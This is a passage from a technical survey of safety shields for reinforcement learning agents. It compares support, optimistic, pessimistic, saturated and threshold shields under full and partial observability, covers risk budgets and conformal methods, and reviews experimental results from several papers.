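Counting allowed actions is a poor way to compare shields. For example, a filter that let the robot advance to the dark doors without looking would allow one more action on the landing but then none at the doors. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) instead compares shields by the policies they allow. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a POMDP in which the agent sees the state.) A shield allows a policy if it never changes the policy's choices. One shield is at least as permissive as another if it allows every policy that the other allows. Two shields can each allow a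 policy that the other changes, in which case neither is more permissive.

Heck and colleagues call a shield safe if every policy meets the safety specification once the shield has corrected it. A shield is maximally permissive if it allows every policy that meets the specification on its own. A shield with both properties allows exactly the safe policies, so no safe shield can allow more.

### With no tolerance for failure

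If the agent sees the state and must avoid the bad states with certainty, a true-state shield like the delivery drone's has both properties. Heck and colleagues credit this result to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018).

Among policies that use only observations, the support shield is also both safe and maximally permissive. It is safe because a policy that takes only allowed actions never leaves the winning region. To see that it is maximally permissive, suppose some policy takes a blocked action after a history that can occur. The shield blocks an action only if at least one support that can follow it isn't winning. The policy therefore reaches such a support with positive probability, and from there every policy has some chance of entering a bad state, so the policy wasn't safe.

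This works because the shield observes every action the agent takes, so the support depends only on the history and not on which other actions the shield would have allowed. Allowing one more action creates new histories, but it adds no states to the supports of existing ones. The shield can therefore evaluate each action separately.

No safe shield is more permissive than a support shield with an exact model and the full winning region, because any other safe shield would also change every policy that it changes. This holds only if the agent has no information that the shield lacks. If the robot has a camera whose images never reach the shield, it may know which door is safe while the shield still blocks the advance. A shield that received the same images would allow more.

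Reach-avoid specifications complicate the result even with zero tolerance. Heck and colleagues prove that shields allow "history mixing": if a shield allows a set of policies, it also allows any policy if each of its histories could have come from some policy in the set. A shield that lets the two-door robot wait any number of times before it looks therefore also lets it wait forever. So no shield can both allow every successful policy and guarantee that every policy it allows reaches the goal, which is why Junges and colleagues need their fairness condition.

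### Permitting events that the controller cannot see

Supervisory control theory, which grew out of work by Ramadge and Wonham in the 1980s, studies a slightly different filter. The controller enables a set of events instead of approving one action at a time, and the machine it controls may then produce any event in that set. The controller can't necessarily disable or observe every event. Each time it observes one, it chooses a new set to enable.

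Cui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Prediction-Based Properties of Discrete-Event Systems*, describe how such a controller keeps track of the state. Let q be the set of possible states just after the last observed event, and let γ be the set of events that the controller now enables. Before the next observed event, the machine may be in any state in

UR_γ(q) = { states reachable from a state in q through unobservable events in γ }.

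A larger γ can make this set larger, so the controller's information depends on which actions it permits. This is never the case for a shield that observes every action.

A variant of the two-door example shows the consequence. The doors are dark and the robot can't look, but the controller knows that the pit starts on the left. A machine behind the doors can swap the pit and the room while the robot is on the landing. The controller can lock the machine. It observes when the robot advances or goes through a door, but it can't observe a swap. The example uses an avoid specification, so a robot that stands still at the doors counts as safe.

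| Controller | Permits on the landing | Possible states at the doors | Permits at the doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine free | swap, advance | doors-L, doors-R | nothing |
| Machine locked | advance | doors-L | right |
| Both combined | swap, advance | doors-L, doors-R | right |

A controller that leaves the machine free permits more on the landing, but it then cannot determine where the pit is and has to block both doors. A controller that locks the machine can let the robot go right. Both are safe, but a controller that permits whatever either of them permits is not, because it lets the machine swap and then lets the robot walk into the pit. A largest safe controller would have to permit at least as much as this combined one, so none exists.

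*Discussion on Supervisory Control by Solving Automata Equation* (Bushkov, Yevtushenko and Villa, 2009) gives an even smaller example. A machine can do a and then b, but it must not complete the sequence. The controller observes only b. Enabling a alone is safe because b then never follows. Enabling b alone is also safe because the machine can't begin with b. Enabling both is unsafe because the controller can't detect a, so it can't determine when to disable b.

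The result goes back to the first studies of partial observation in this theory. Lin and Wonham's *On Observability of Discrete-Event Systems* (1988) and Cieslak, Desclaux, Fawaz and Varaiya's *Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Processes with Partial Observations* (1988) examine which behaviors a controller can enforce when it can't observe some events. The controller must never have to enable an event after one sequence and disable it after another that looks the same. Two behaviors can each meet this condition while their union doesn't.

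The same effect can compromise secrecy instead of safety. Xie, Yin and Li (2020), in *Opacity Enforcing Supervisory Control using Non-deterministic Supervisors*, describe a system with two unobservable events. If the controller enables both at once, the system can reach a state that it can't reach with only one enabled, and the next event reveals a secret.

Writers in this field also use "maximally permissive" in a weaker sense than Heck and colleagues do. Cui and colleagues prove that their method finds a maximally permissive controller, but their own example has two solutions, neither of which contains the other. The phrase can therefore only mean that no valid controller permits strictly more. Several controllers may fit that description and still permit quite different behavior.

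Bushkov and colleagues also show that a largest controller does exist if the task has a solution and the controller can observe every event it can disable. The controller then can't disable any unobservable event, so the possible states depend only on what it has observed.

The modified two-door example could meet this condition in two ways. If a bell rang at each swap, the controller could leave the machine free, keep track of the pit and always open the safe door. If instead the controller could not lock the machine, the better alternative would no longer exist and the largest controller would block both doors, so a largest solution can still be restrictive.

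An ordinary shield meets the condition because it can block only the agent's actions, and it observes all of them. It can't block hidden changes of state, so not observing them doesn't matter. A pre-shield that sends the agent a list of allowed actions and never observes which one the agent took would not meet the condition. Its designer might have to choose between several safe shields, none of which allows everything the others allow.

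### When some failures are acceptable

Even when a shield has access to the full state, there may be no single most permissive safe shield if the user accepts some risk. Heck and colleagues prove this with a five-state model. From the start state, the agent moves to room 1 or room 2 with equal probability. Each room has a safe action, which leads to the goal, and a risky action, which always leads to a bad state. The user accepts a failure probability of at most 0.5.

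| Policy | In room 1 | In room 2 | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | risky | safe | 0.5 |
| Q | safe | risky | 0.5 |
| R | risky | risky | 1 |

P and Q are within the limit, so a maximally permissive shield has to allow both. To allow P, it must allow the risky action in room 1, and to allow Q, it must allow that action in room 2. But then it also allows R, which always fails. So no shield is both safe and maximally permissive.

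The proof extends to every limit strictly between 0 and 1 by adding a first step that sends some runs straight to the goal or to the bad state. For a limit of 0.1, 5% of runs fail at this step, 85% reach the goal and the remaining 10% go on to the two rooms. The total risk is then within the limit exactly when at most half of that 10% fail.

The risk limit applies to all possible runs together, but the shield observes only one of them. In room 1, it can't determine what the agent would have done in room 2. If the limit is zero, it doesn't need to, because the total risk is zero exactly when the risk in every branch is zero. If the limit is positive, whether some risk is acceptable in one branch depends on how much is taken in the others.

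### Assuming the best or the worst about the other branches

Even along a single path, a shield has to track the risk the agent has already taken. In another example from Heck and colleagues, an agent passes through three stages. In each of the first two, it can take a shortcut that fails 10% of the time or a detour that never fails. The last stage fails 10% of the time whatever the agent does. The total risk is 10% with no shortcuts, 19% with one and 27.1% with two. If the user accepts a risk of up to 20%, the agent may take the second shortcut only if it skipped the first.

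An earlier design, the δ-shield, limits how much each choice may raise the risk. Each shortcut raises the lowest risk still attainable from 10% to 19%, so a δ-shield that allows one shortcut allows both, and the agent exceeds the overall risk limit.

The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues adds up the risk along the path. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of failure that any policy can achieve from state s, and let Q(s, d) be the lowest that remains achievable after choice d. The incurred risk of a history is

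Σₖ p(hₖ) · ( Q(sₖ, dₖ) − V(sₖ) ),

where p(hₖ) is the probability of reaching step k with the choices made so far. The shield lets the agent choose freely as long as this sum stays within the limit minus V at the start. In the example, the budget is 20 − 10 = 10 percentage points. The first shortcut costs 9 points, and the second would cost a further 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the shield blocks the second. If the agent takes the detour first, the second shortcut costs 9 points and the shield allows it.

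The optimistic shield treats the agent as if it would have acted as safely as possible in every branch it didn't enter. It allows every safe policy, but it guarantees only that the choices along each path, taken separately, match those of some safe policy. In the model with two rooms, the risk from the risky action is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 in either room, which is just within the budget, so the shield allows policy R.

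The pessimistic shield assumes the opposite, that the agent would have taken the greatest possible risk everywhere else. It blocks every risky choice until the agent has acted safely enough to bring even this worst case within the limit. In the example with the shortcuts, the worst case is 27.1%, so the agent has to lower it by 7.1 percentage points. The shield blocks the first shortcut, which doesn't lower it at all. The detour lowers it by 8.1 points, after which the shield allows everything, including the second shortcut. In the model with two rooms, the shield blocks the risky action in both rooms. The pessimistic shield is always safe, but it changes policies P and Q, which were already safe.

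### Shields that leave no unused room

Some safe shields lie between these two extremes, allowing the risky action in one room and blocking it in the other. Each is saturated, meaning it can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. If policies may choose at random, this model has infinitely many saturated shields. For any p between 0 and 1, a shield can allow the risky action with probability up to p in room 1 and up to 1 − p in room 2, because the total risk is then at most 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5.

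Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield exists for every MDP and every limit. Their general proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no method for finding such a shield. They also prove that the optimistic shield allows a choice exactly when at least one saturated shield allows it.

When a saturated shield blocks an agent in room 2, another equally safe shield could have let it through, but would have blocked it in room 1 instead. This differs from a zero-risk support shield, where no equally safe shield would have allowed the blocked action. The model and the risk limit don't determine which room should get the risk budget, so the designer has to decide where the agent needs freedom more.

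Heck and colleagues therefore build a shield from the choices an agent actually makes. Their method works through a list of these choices, each with the history before it.

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next choice on the list and add it provisionally, together with the earlier choices that lead up to it.
3. Compute the highest probability of failure among all the policies that the enlarged shield would allow.
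4. Keep the addition if this probability is within the limit. Otherwise discard it, and go on to the next choice.

Suppose the list for the two rooms begins with the risky action in room 1. Allowing that action makes the highest probability of failure 0.5, so the method keeps it. Adding the risky action in room 2 would raise the probability to 1, so the method discards it. If the order were reversed, the method would keep the risky action in room 2 instead. The finished shield matches some saturated shield on every choice in the list. A choice of little use to the agent can still use up the allowed risk if it comes early, so filtering the list beforehand may help.

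The list can come from log files, or the shield can collect it while the agent is running. If the shield collects it, it blocks a risky choice when the agent first makes it and checks the choice after the episode. If the choice passes, the shield allows it from the next episode on.

Allowing each choice as soon as it passes a check can make an episode unsafe. Suppose that the shield starts with only the safest actions, the agent always chooses the risky one, and chance determines whether the agent enters room 1 or room 2. In either room, the shield checks the risky action, finds a worst case of 0.5 and allows it. The resulting shield is safe in both cases, but the first episode fails with certainty because the shield gives the whole budget to whichever room the agent is in. Updating only between episodes prevents this, since the shield then has to divide the budget before the room is determined.

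### How the shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a power-management problem, and two grids in which a drone makes deliveries. The models range from 15 to about 87,000 states. The table shows the results for a greedy agent, which pursues reward and ignores safety, with a limit of 20%. Each table cell gives the probability of failure, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed, both in percent.

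| Model | Failure without shield | Zero-risk | δ-shield (additive) | Optimistic | Built while running | Built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 12.5 | 0 / 2.0 | 12.5 / 73.5 | 12.5 / 100 | 12.5 / 93.6 | 12.5 / 96.8 |
| Power management | 47.9 | 0 / 77.1 | 47.9 / 100 | 16.5 / 100 | 6.2 / 87.0 | 9.7 / 90.8 |
| Drone, small grid | 24.0 | 0 / 20.7 | 24.0 / 100 | 24.2 / 100 | 16.0 / 53.8 | 20.0 / 65.6 |
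| Drone, large grid | 91.2 | 0 / 16.0 | 13.9 / 91.5 | 58.6 / 96.7 | 19.7 / 73.3 | 20.0 / 74.3 |

In the corridor, the agent was within the limit without any shield, yet the zero-risk shield changed 98% of its choices. The constructed shields changed less than 7%. The pessimistic shield, which the table omits, behaved almost exactly like the zero-risk shield in every model, so its theoretical advantage made no practical difference in these models.

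The optimistic shield gave little protection. When an agent moved at random in the large drone grid with a limit of only 1%, the shield allowed practically every choice, and the agent failed in about 78% of runs. This happened because the formula for incurred risk multiplies each risk by the probability of the path so far. That probability becomes tiny after many random steps, so the agent hardly ever uses up its budget on any one path.

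The constructed shields are provably safe, and in most of the tests they allowed more than any other shield that stayed within the limit. The additive δ-shield did better in a few cases, such as the greedy agent in the large drone grid, but it had no guarantee of staying within the limit there. In the power-management problem, it let the greedy agent fail almost half the time.

The main weakness of the constructed shields is that they need a lot of data. They allow a risky choice only after a history on their list, and an agent that moves at random rarely repeats a long history. In the small drone grid with a 20% limit, a shield built from a million steps of the random agent allowed 72.2% of the agent's choices, no more than the zero-risk shield. A version without memory, which treats a state the same way whatever came before, allowed 81.2% with a 2.7% risk. But for the greedy agent in the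 large grid, the version without memory was no better than the zero-risk shield, because it can't account for how much risk the agent has already run.

These shares measure how often a shield interfered with one particular agent, not which set of policies the shield allows. Two saturated shields can be equally good by the formal definition yet interfere with a given agent at very different rates. For example, a shield that allows the risky action only in room 1 never interferes with policy P but interferes with policy Q every time.

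The shield that updates while running handled 700 to 1,800 choices per second, compared with 2,200 to 2,900 for the zero-risk shield, so speed was not a serious obstacle. The updating shield does slow down as episodes get longer.

### When the state is hidden as well

The agent sees the state in all these models. The impossibility result still applies to POMDPs because an MDP is a POMDP whose observations reveal the state, so the two-room model is a counterexample for both.

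The same conflict arises when the state really is hidden, with the two possible observations in place of the two rooms. In the two-door example with dark doors, a look is right with probability 0.85. If the pit is equally likely to be on either side, a single look is equally likely to indicate left or right. One policy looks once, trusts the look if it indicates a pit on the left, and otherwise waits forever. It fails with probability 0.5 × 0.15 = 7.5%. The mirror-image policy, which trusts only a look that indicates a pit on the right, has the same risk. If the user accepts a 7.5% risk, each policy is acceptable on its own. But a shield that allows both also allows the robot to trust its look in either case, and that robot fails with probability 15%.

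It is less clear how far the remedies carry over to partial observability. A designer can treat each belief as a state of a fully observed model. If the task lasts a fixed number of steps, only finitely many histories and beliefs can occur, so the definitions of optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields still make sense. The number of histories, however, grows exponentially with the number of steps. Without a fixed end, there may be infinitely many beliefs, but Heck and colleagues assume a finite set of states throughout. They treat partial observability as a separate line of research and neither prove nor test their constructions for it.

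The constructed shields depend on V, the lowest achievable risk, because they fall back on the safest actions after any history that isn't on the list. When the state is hidden, the designer would need V for beliefs, which is much harder to compute. If the estimate is too low, the check in step 3 can pass an unsafe shield. A designer who has a fallback policy with a proven risk bound could perhaps use that bound instead, but the shield would be stricter.

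Noisy observations are a further problem for the version without memory, because exact beliefs may seldom recur. The shield would then have to group similar beliefs or histories to learn anything from its list. Heck and colleagues outline shields that group histories by their last few steps, but they warn that the construction may not work for other groupings, for example if the group doesn't determine the current state. In a POMDP, even the full history often doesn't determine the current state.

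## What does accepting a small risk of failure buy?

A designer who accepts some risk would ideally compute the lowest achievable risk for every belief, but this is rarely feasible. A threshold shield instead uses the outputs of a true-state shield, which is much easier to compute, and weights the output for each state by the probability that the belief assigns to that state.

### Adding up the belief

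Scarbro and Mangal give each action a a score under the current belief b:

φₐ(b) = Σ b(s), with the sum over all states s for which a is in T(s).

As before, T(s) is the set of actions that the true-state shield allows in state s, so the score φₐ(b) is the probability that this shield would allow a in the current state. The threshold shield allows a if the score is at least β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.

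This rule makes noisy sensing useful again. In the two-door example, suppose each look is correct with probability 0.85 and β is 0.99. Going right is safe only in doors-L, so its score is the belief that the pit is on the left. If every look indicates "left", that belief first passes 0.99 after the third look, and the shield then allows the robot to go right, which a support shield would never do.

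The robot can choose a door even when its looks disagree. Each "left" multiplies the odds that the pit is on the left by 0.85/0.15, and each "right" divides them by the same number, so only the lead of one answer over the other matters. A robot that keeps looking until one answer leads by three needs 4.2 looks on average and picks the wrong door in 0.55% of runs.

### What the score leaves out

The threshold shield allows the right door after three looks, but it doesn't make the robot stay on the landing until then. A true-state shield allows the advance in both landing-L and landing-R, so the advance scores 1 before the robot has looked. If the doors are dark, the robot can't look again once it reaches them.

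| Agreeing looks before the advance | Score of the advance | Score of the better door | At the doors, with β = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | stuck |
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 | stuck |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9698 | stuck |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9945 | one door allowed |

A stricter threshold doesn't help, because at β = 1 the threshold rule becomes the intersection rule, which still allows the advance. Even then, a threshold shield differs from a support shield, which also checks what the robot will know at the doors. With β at 0.5 or lower, the robot never gets stuck, but it picks the wrong door half the time if it hasn't looked.

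The designer could fix the rule by scoring each action by the highest probability of staying safe that any observation-only policy can achieve after it. Advancing would then score 0.5 before any look and 0.9945 after three agreeing looks, so the shield would keep the robot on the landing until the third look. Looking would always score 1 under an avoid specification, because the robot can keep looking forever. But this score requires the calculation over beliefs that the threshold rule was meant to avoid. Scarbro and Mangal start from a true-state shield because computing a shield directly over beliefs scales poorly.

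QMDP, a shortcut used in planning research, has the same defect. It computes the value of each action as if the state were visible, then averages these values over the belief. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) explains that this assumes all uncertainty about the state disappears after one step. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) notes that QMDP therefore ignores the value of gathering information later. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) points out that a planner built this way has no reason to take an informative action. The threshold score is the same kind of average, with "allowed" counted as 1 and "blocked" as 0. On the landing, it gives looking, waiting and advancing the same score.

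An agent that plans ahead can avoid getting stuck, but only if its plan takes the shield into account. Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024), in *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, point out that a planner can choose badly if a separate shield blocks actions its plan relied on. Suppose the robot gets 100 points at the goal, loses 10 for each look and gets nothing for falling into the pit. A planner that ignores the shield looks once and advances, expecting 75 points. At the doors, the better one has only a 0.85 chance of being safe, so the shield blocks both and the robot ends with −10 points. A planner that applies the shield's threshold at every future belief keeps looking until it has seen one answer three more times than the other, and earns about 57 points on average.

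Zhitnikov and Indelman build the safety limit into the search. Their planner explores a tree of future actions and observations, removes the actions that violate the limit, and corrects the value estimates that those actions had influenced. A learning agent could also learn to account for the limit if it trained with the shield on and lost reward when it got stuck. Scarbro and Mangal trained their controllers without a shield, so the controllers could not learn this.

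Another remedy is to let a stuck agent continue at a higher risk. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield for visible states that normally allows every action whose probability of safety meets a threshold. If no action does, it allows the safest one available and any that come close to it, however risky they are. With this fallback, a robot that reached the dark doors after one look could take the better door, at a risk of 15% instead of the intended 1%. A robot that hadn't looked could take either door, at a risk of 50%.

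### Small risks add up

Even when the agent never gets stuck, β limits the risk of a single step only. Scarbro and Mangal derive a bound for a whole run from three numbers. The first is β. The second, γ, is the one-step chance of staying safe: an action that the true-state shield allows keeps the agent within a chosen set of safe states with probability at least γ. The third is the horizon H, the number of steps in the run. If the agent starts in the safe set and takes only allowed actions, then

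Pr(safe for H steps) ≥ (β·γ)ᴴ.

To see why, suppose the agent has stayed safe so far. The true-state shield would allow its next action with probability at least β, and if the shield would allow it, the agent stays safe with probability at least γ. The agent therefore stays safe at each step with probability at least βγ, whatever happened before. Multiplying these probabilities over all the steps gives the bound, and the table shows how quickly it falls.

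| βγ | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.774 | 0.358 | 0.006 |
| 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.818 | 0.366 |
| 0.9995 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.951 |

A level of 0.95 per step guarantees only about a 36% chance of getting through 20 steps. To guarantee 99% over those 20 steps, the designer needs a level of about 0.9995 per step. In Scarbro and Mangal's test problems, γ is 1, so β causes the whole decline.

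The bound can be far too pessimistic, because it is calculated as if every step used the full allowance and every action the true-state shield would block led to failure. In the two-door example, a robot that looks three times, advances and goes through a door takes five steps, so the bound at β = 0.99 is 0.951. If the three looks agree, the robot's actual probability of staying safe is 0.9945, because only the last step is risky.

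A small risk of failure adds up when the agent takes it repeatedly. Suppose the robot has to pass 20 landings in a row, each with two doors and a pit. If it waits for a lead of three at every landing, it fails on 10.4% of runs, even though each choice meets the 0.99 threshold. To bring the failure rate below 1%, it needs a lead of five at each landing. This raises the average number of looks from 4.2 to 7.1 per landing, and from about 85 to 143 for the whole course.

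Seeing the state doesn't prevent this accumulation. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, study a shield that sees the true state and looks n steps ahead. It allows an action if some policy could then keep the risk of failure within those n steps to at most λ. They prove that an agent that never gets stuck fails within n′ steps with probability at most

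1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ′.

With λ = 0.05 and 20 steps, this is 64%. The lookahead n doesn't appear in the formula, so planning further ahead doesn't improve the guarantee, though it may help in a particular system. Each check assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterward, but at the next step the agent can take another action that uses up the tolerance.

### A limit on the whole run

A designer can instead limit the probability of any failure during the run. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (2021) writes such a limit for collisions as

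Pr(a collision by step T) ≤ ρ₀ + δ·T,

where ρ₀ is a fixed allowance and δ is the amount added at each step. If δ is zero, the limit covers a whole task, however long it takes. If ρ₀ is zero, the allowance grows with time, which suits a machine that runs indefinitely.

The simplest way to enforce a limit on total risk is to give every step an equal share, but this wastes most of the allowance if only a few steps are risky. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) criticises earlier methods for this. Suppose the user accepts a 1% risk over a 20-step run with a single pair of doors. An equal share is 0.05% per step, so the robot needs a lead of five before it may take a door. The other 19 shares go unused, because looking and advancing can't harm the robot. If the designer reserves the whole 1% for the door, a lead of three is enough.

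A total limit can also allow a choice that a threshold blocks. The robot that trusts a single look only if it indicates a pit on the left has an overall risk of 7.5%, but a 15% risk whenever it goes through a door. A total limit of 10% allows this policy, while a threshold of 0.9 blocks the door. Zhitnikov and Indelman object to limits averaged over possible futures because a low risk in one future can offset a high risk in another, so their planner applies the limit to each future belief. The better limit depends on whether the user cares about the accident rate across many runs or wants to rule out any single decision this risky.

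*Vulcan* (2018) limits the total risk of failure for agents that see their state. It combines the immediate failure probabilities of the actions taken so far, and constrains each history so that together the constraints keep the total risk within the limit. The impossibility theorem of Heck and colleagues still applies to any shield that enforces such a limit.

### When the sensor's error rates are uncertain

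These calculations all assume that the designer knows how often the robot's look is right. But the designer has to estimate this from data, and if the estimate is too high, the robot becomes confident too soon. Suppose the look was right in 85 of 100 trials with the pit on each side. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 76.5% to 91.4%. If the true accuracy is at the lower end, three agreeing looks give a belief of 0.972, so the robot needs a fourth to pass the 0.99 threshold.

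Scarbro and Mangal's shield works with such intervals. It keeps a set of beliefs instead of a single one and allows an action only if the action scores at least β under every belief in the set. They illustrate this with a two-state system that never changes state. Before the agent receives an observation, its belief in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. State 1 produces this observation with probability between 0.7 and 0.9, and state 2 with probability between 0.2 and 0.4.

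The new belief in state 1 is lowest if the old belief was 0.4, state 1 was as unlikely as possible to produce the observation, and state 2 was as likely as possible to do so:

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13, or about 0.538.

The opposite extremes give 27/31, or about 0.871. If an action is safe only in state 1, its worst-case score is 7/13, or about 0.538, so the shield blocks it at β = 0.6. A shield that used the midpoint of every range would put the belief at 0.727 and allow the action. If the agent receives the same observation again, the worst case rises to 0.671, and the worst-case shield allows the action too.

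The method is cautious in three respects, and each can make the shield block more.

- **The confidence intervals** are wide. Scarbro and Mangal use the Clopper–Pearson method, which guarantees its coverage for any sample size but gives wider intervals than some alternatives. All the intervals must also be correct at once, so the method divides the accepted chance of error among them. With 16 states and 16 observations there are 256 intervals, and a total error chance of 5% leaves about 0.02% for each.
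- **The error rates may vary at each step** within their intervals, even if the real sensor's rates are constant. Suppose the belief in state 1 is 0.5, and the agent receives the observation from the example and then the opposite one. With constant rates, the worst-case belief in state 1 is 0.27. If the rates can change between the two observations, it is 0.18. This covers sensors whose accuracy really does vary, and it saves the shield from reworking the whole history at every step.
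- **The relaxed belief set** includes beliefs that no history could produce. The exact set soon becomes too complicated to compute, so the shield stores only a lower and an upper bound on the probability of each state. Suppose only two beliefs are possible, one split evenly between states 1 and 3 and the other between states 2 and 4. Every state then has a probability between 0 and 0.5, and those bounds also permit an even split between states 1 and 2. An action that is safe only in states 3 and 4 scores 0.5 under both real beliefs but 0 under this spurious one.

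The method's guarantee has two levels of probability. If the intervals have a joint confidence of 95%, then with probability at least 0.95 over the training data, the agent's chance of staying safe for H steps is at least (βγ)ᴴ. For β = 0.95, γ = 1 and 20 steps, the designer can be 95% confident that the chance of a safe run is at least about 36%. The guarantee holds only if the sensor's error rates in use lie within the intervals, so it may fail if the camera is used in fog that was absent from the training data.

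This caution does not correct the defect at the landing. The advance scores 1 under every possible belief, so the interval shield also allows it before the robot has looked. The shield then requires stronger evidence at the doors, where the robot can no longer collect any. After three agreeing looks, for example, a shield that relies on the 85% estimate lets the robot through a door, while the interval shield leaves it stuck.

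Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues accept sensor errors in a different way, by using conformal prediction to turn each camera image into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 99%. The particle filter of Vahs and colleagues also uses conformal prediction. The shield then applies the intersection rule to this set. The method needs no model of how the camera produces its images, but it assumes that the images in use resemble those used for calibration. The shield can break this assumption because it changes which states the agent visits.

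Each set depends only on the current image, so evidence from repeated looks doesn't accumulate. If each look by the two-door robot is right 85% of the time, a 99% guarantee requires a set that nearly always contains both states, even after three looks that agree. Scarbro and colleagues leave a safety guarantee for the complete system to future work. The guarantee they aim for also assumes perfect perception after the current action, which they acknowledge is optimistic.

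### Switching the shield off after training

Carr and colleagues instead consider using the shield to protect the agent early in training and then removing it. They suggest this when the shield is too conservative and entering a bad state is unfortunate but not a safety matter. Removing the shield may also make the trained agent easier to verify formally. However, the state estimator has to stay if the agent uses its output to choose actions.

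An agent that suddenly loses its shield may be badly prepared, because it has never taken a blocked action and so hasn't learned from experience that the action is bad. For example, a robot in the two-door example that trained behind a support shield has never advanced without looking. Without the shield, it may try this to save a step, and at even odds it falls into the pit half the time.

Carr and colleagues therefore also tried removing the shield gradually, by applying it with probability p and lowering p from 1 to 0 over time. The agent occasionally takes a formerly blocked action, receives the penalty if it goes wrong, and learns to avoid it while the shield still prevents most of these mistakes. The agent also keeps what it learned about reaching the goal, which it might rarely have reached without the shield. In their tests, gradual removal led to far fewer violations than sudden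 removal, but some still occurred.

The shield's guarantee ends as soon as p falls below 1. Safety then depends on what the agent has learned, and nothing limits the risk of an action the way β does. Without the shield, the robot by the loose ledge can take its one-in-a-thousand risk, but the robot can also advance to the dark doors without looking. The agent has to learn the difference from rewards and penalties, and a fall that happens once in a thousand attempts may not occur at all during training.

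## How much do the different shields over-restrict in experiments?

Experiments rarely count the harmless actions that a shield blocks. Most record how runs end, and each measure can be misleading when used alone.

### Failures, stuck runs and rewards

A run fails if the agent enters a bad state, and gets stuck if the shield blocks every action. Scarbro and Mangal call a run safe if neither happens within a fixed number of steps. Other studies report how often the agent reaches its goal, or the return (the total reward from a run).

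These measures can give different results even in the two-door example. Suppose the doors are dark, the pit is equally likely to be on either side, and each look is right with probability 0.85.

| Shield and behavior | Fails | Stuck | Safe | Reaches the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield, robot guesses | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Support shield, reach-avoid | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Support shield, avoid | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
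| Threshold shield (β = 0.99), robot advances without looking | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Threshold shield (β = 0.99), robot waits for a lead of three | 0.55% | 0% | 99.45% | 99.45% |

The three cases in which the robot never reaches the goal look best if we compare only failure rates. A shield that blocks every action prevents all failures, and a run that gets stuck early can't fail later. The safe rate can also be misleading because it counts a robot that stays on the landing forever as a success.

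A shield that allows no action is a bigger problem for some machines than for others. A robot on a landing can stand still, but an aircraft rolling along a runway needs a fallback.

### Zero violations at little cost in reward

Carr and colleagues tested the support shield on six grid problems with 37 to 5,976 states. Four were Obstacle (the maze with static traps), Refuel, Evade and Avoid. The other two were Rocks, in which the agent collects valuable rocks and leaves dangerous ones, and Intercept, in which it must catch a robot before the robot leaves the grid. Each shield took less than three minutes to compute. They used five learning algorithms and report most results for REINFORCE, which updates the policy after complete episodes.

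The table gives their violation counts for REINFORCE, averaged over the six problems.

| Use of the shield | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

These figures must be the number of episodes, out of 5,000, that had a violation. The caption labels them violations per episode, but according to the same caption, an episode can have at most one. Without a shield, the agent entered a bad state in 63% of its training episodes.

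In Carr and colleagues' learning curves for the removal experiments, the shield stays fully on for the first 1,000 episodes. If the same is true of the table, agents that suddenly lost their shield had a violation in 47% of the remaining 4,000 episodes, not far below the rate for agents that never had one. With gradual removal, the rate was below 1%.

Shielded agents also learned faster in most of the problems. In Obstacle, an agent that moves at random crashes after about 12 steps without the shield, but with the shield it reaches the exit after about 47 steps on average. The unshielded agent seldom survives long enough to find the reward, so it has little to learn from.

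The shield helps by blocking actions as well as through the information it contains. In the Obstacle environment, Carr and colleagues gave an unshielded agent the current observation, the belief support and the list of actions the shield would allow. A shielded agent given only the observation still did far better.

In Evade, where the blocked collisions were very unlikely anyway, the shield made little difference and often didn't restrict the agent at all.

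The removal experiments also give a hint of how much reward agents lose because of the shield. After gradual removal, agents could take any action but earned about as much as agents that kept the shield. If the shield had been blocking valuable actions, some of these agents might have discovered them and improved. This evidence is indirect, because an agent trained with a shield may keep its habits after the shield is gone. The clear exception is Refuel with very short episodes, in which the shielded rover ran out of time.

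These agents never got stuck, because they started in the winning region of a reach-avoid shield, so over-restriction could only show up as lower reward or longer runs.

### Five shields on four problems

Scarbro and Mangal count stuck runs separately, which makes their experiments the most direct test of over-restriction under partial observability. They compare five shields.

- The **support shield** ignores probabilities.
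- The **memoryless shield** applies a threshold to a belief based on the current observation alone.
- The **single-belief shield** is the ordinary threshold shield, which uses the whole history and treats the estimated error rates as exact.
- The **interval shield** requires an action to pass the threshold under every belief that the error intervals allow.
- The **sampling shield** is a cheaper version of the interval shield. It checks up to 500 sampled beliefs, so it can miss the worst one.

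The problems differ in how many observations the agent can receive.

| Problem | States | Observations | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (keeping an aircraft on the centerline) | 16 | 16 | 20 |
| Obstacle (maze with traps) | 50 | 3 | 25 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 82 | 82 | 15 |
| Refuel (rover with limited fuel) | 344 | 29 | 30 |

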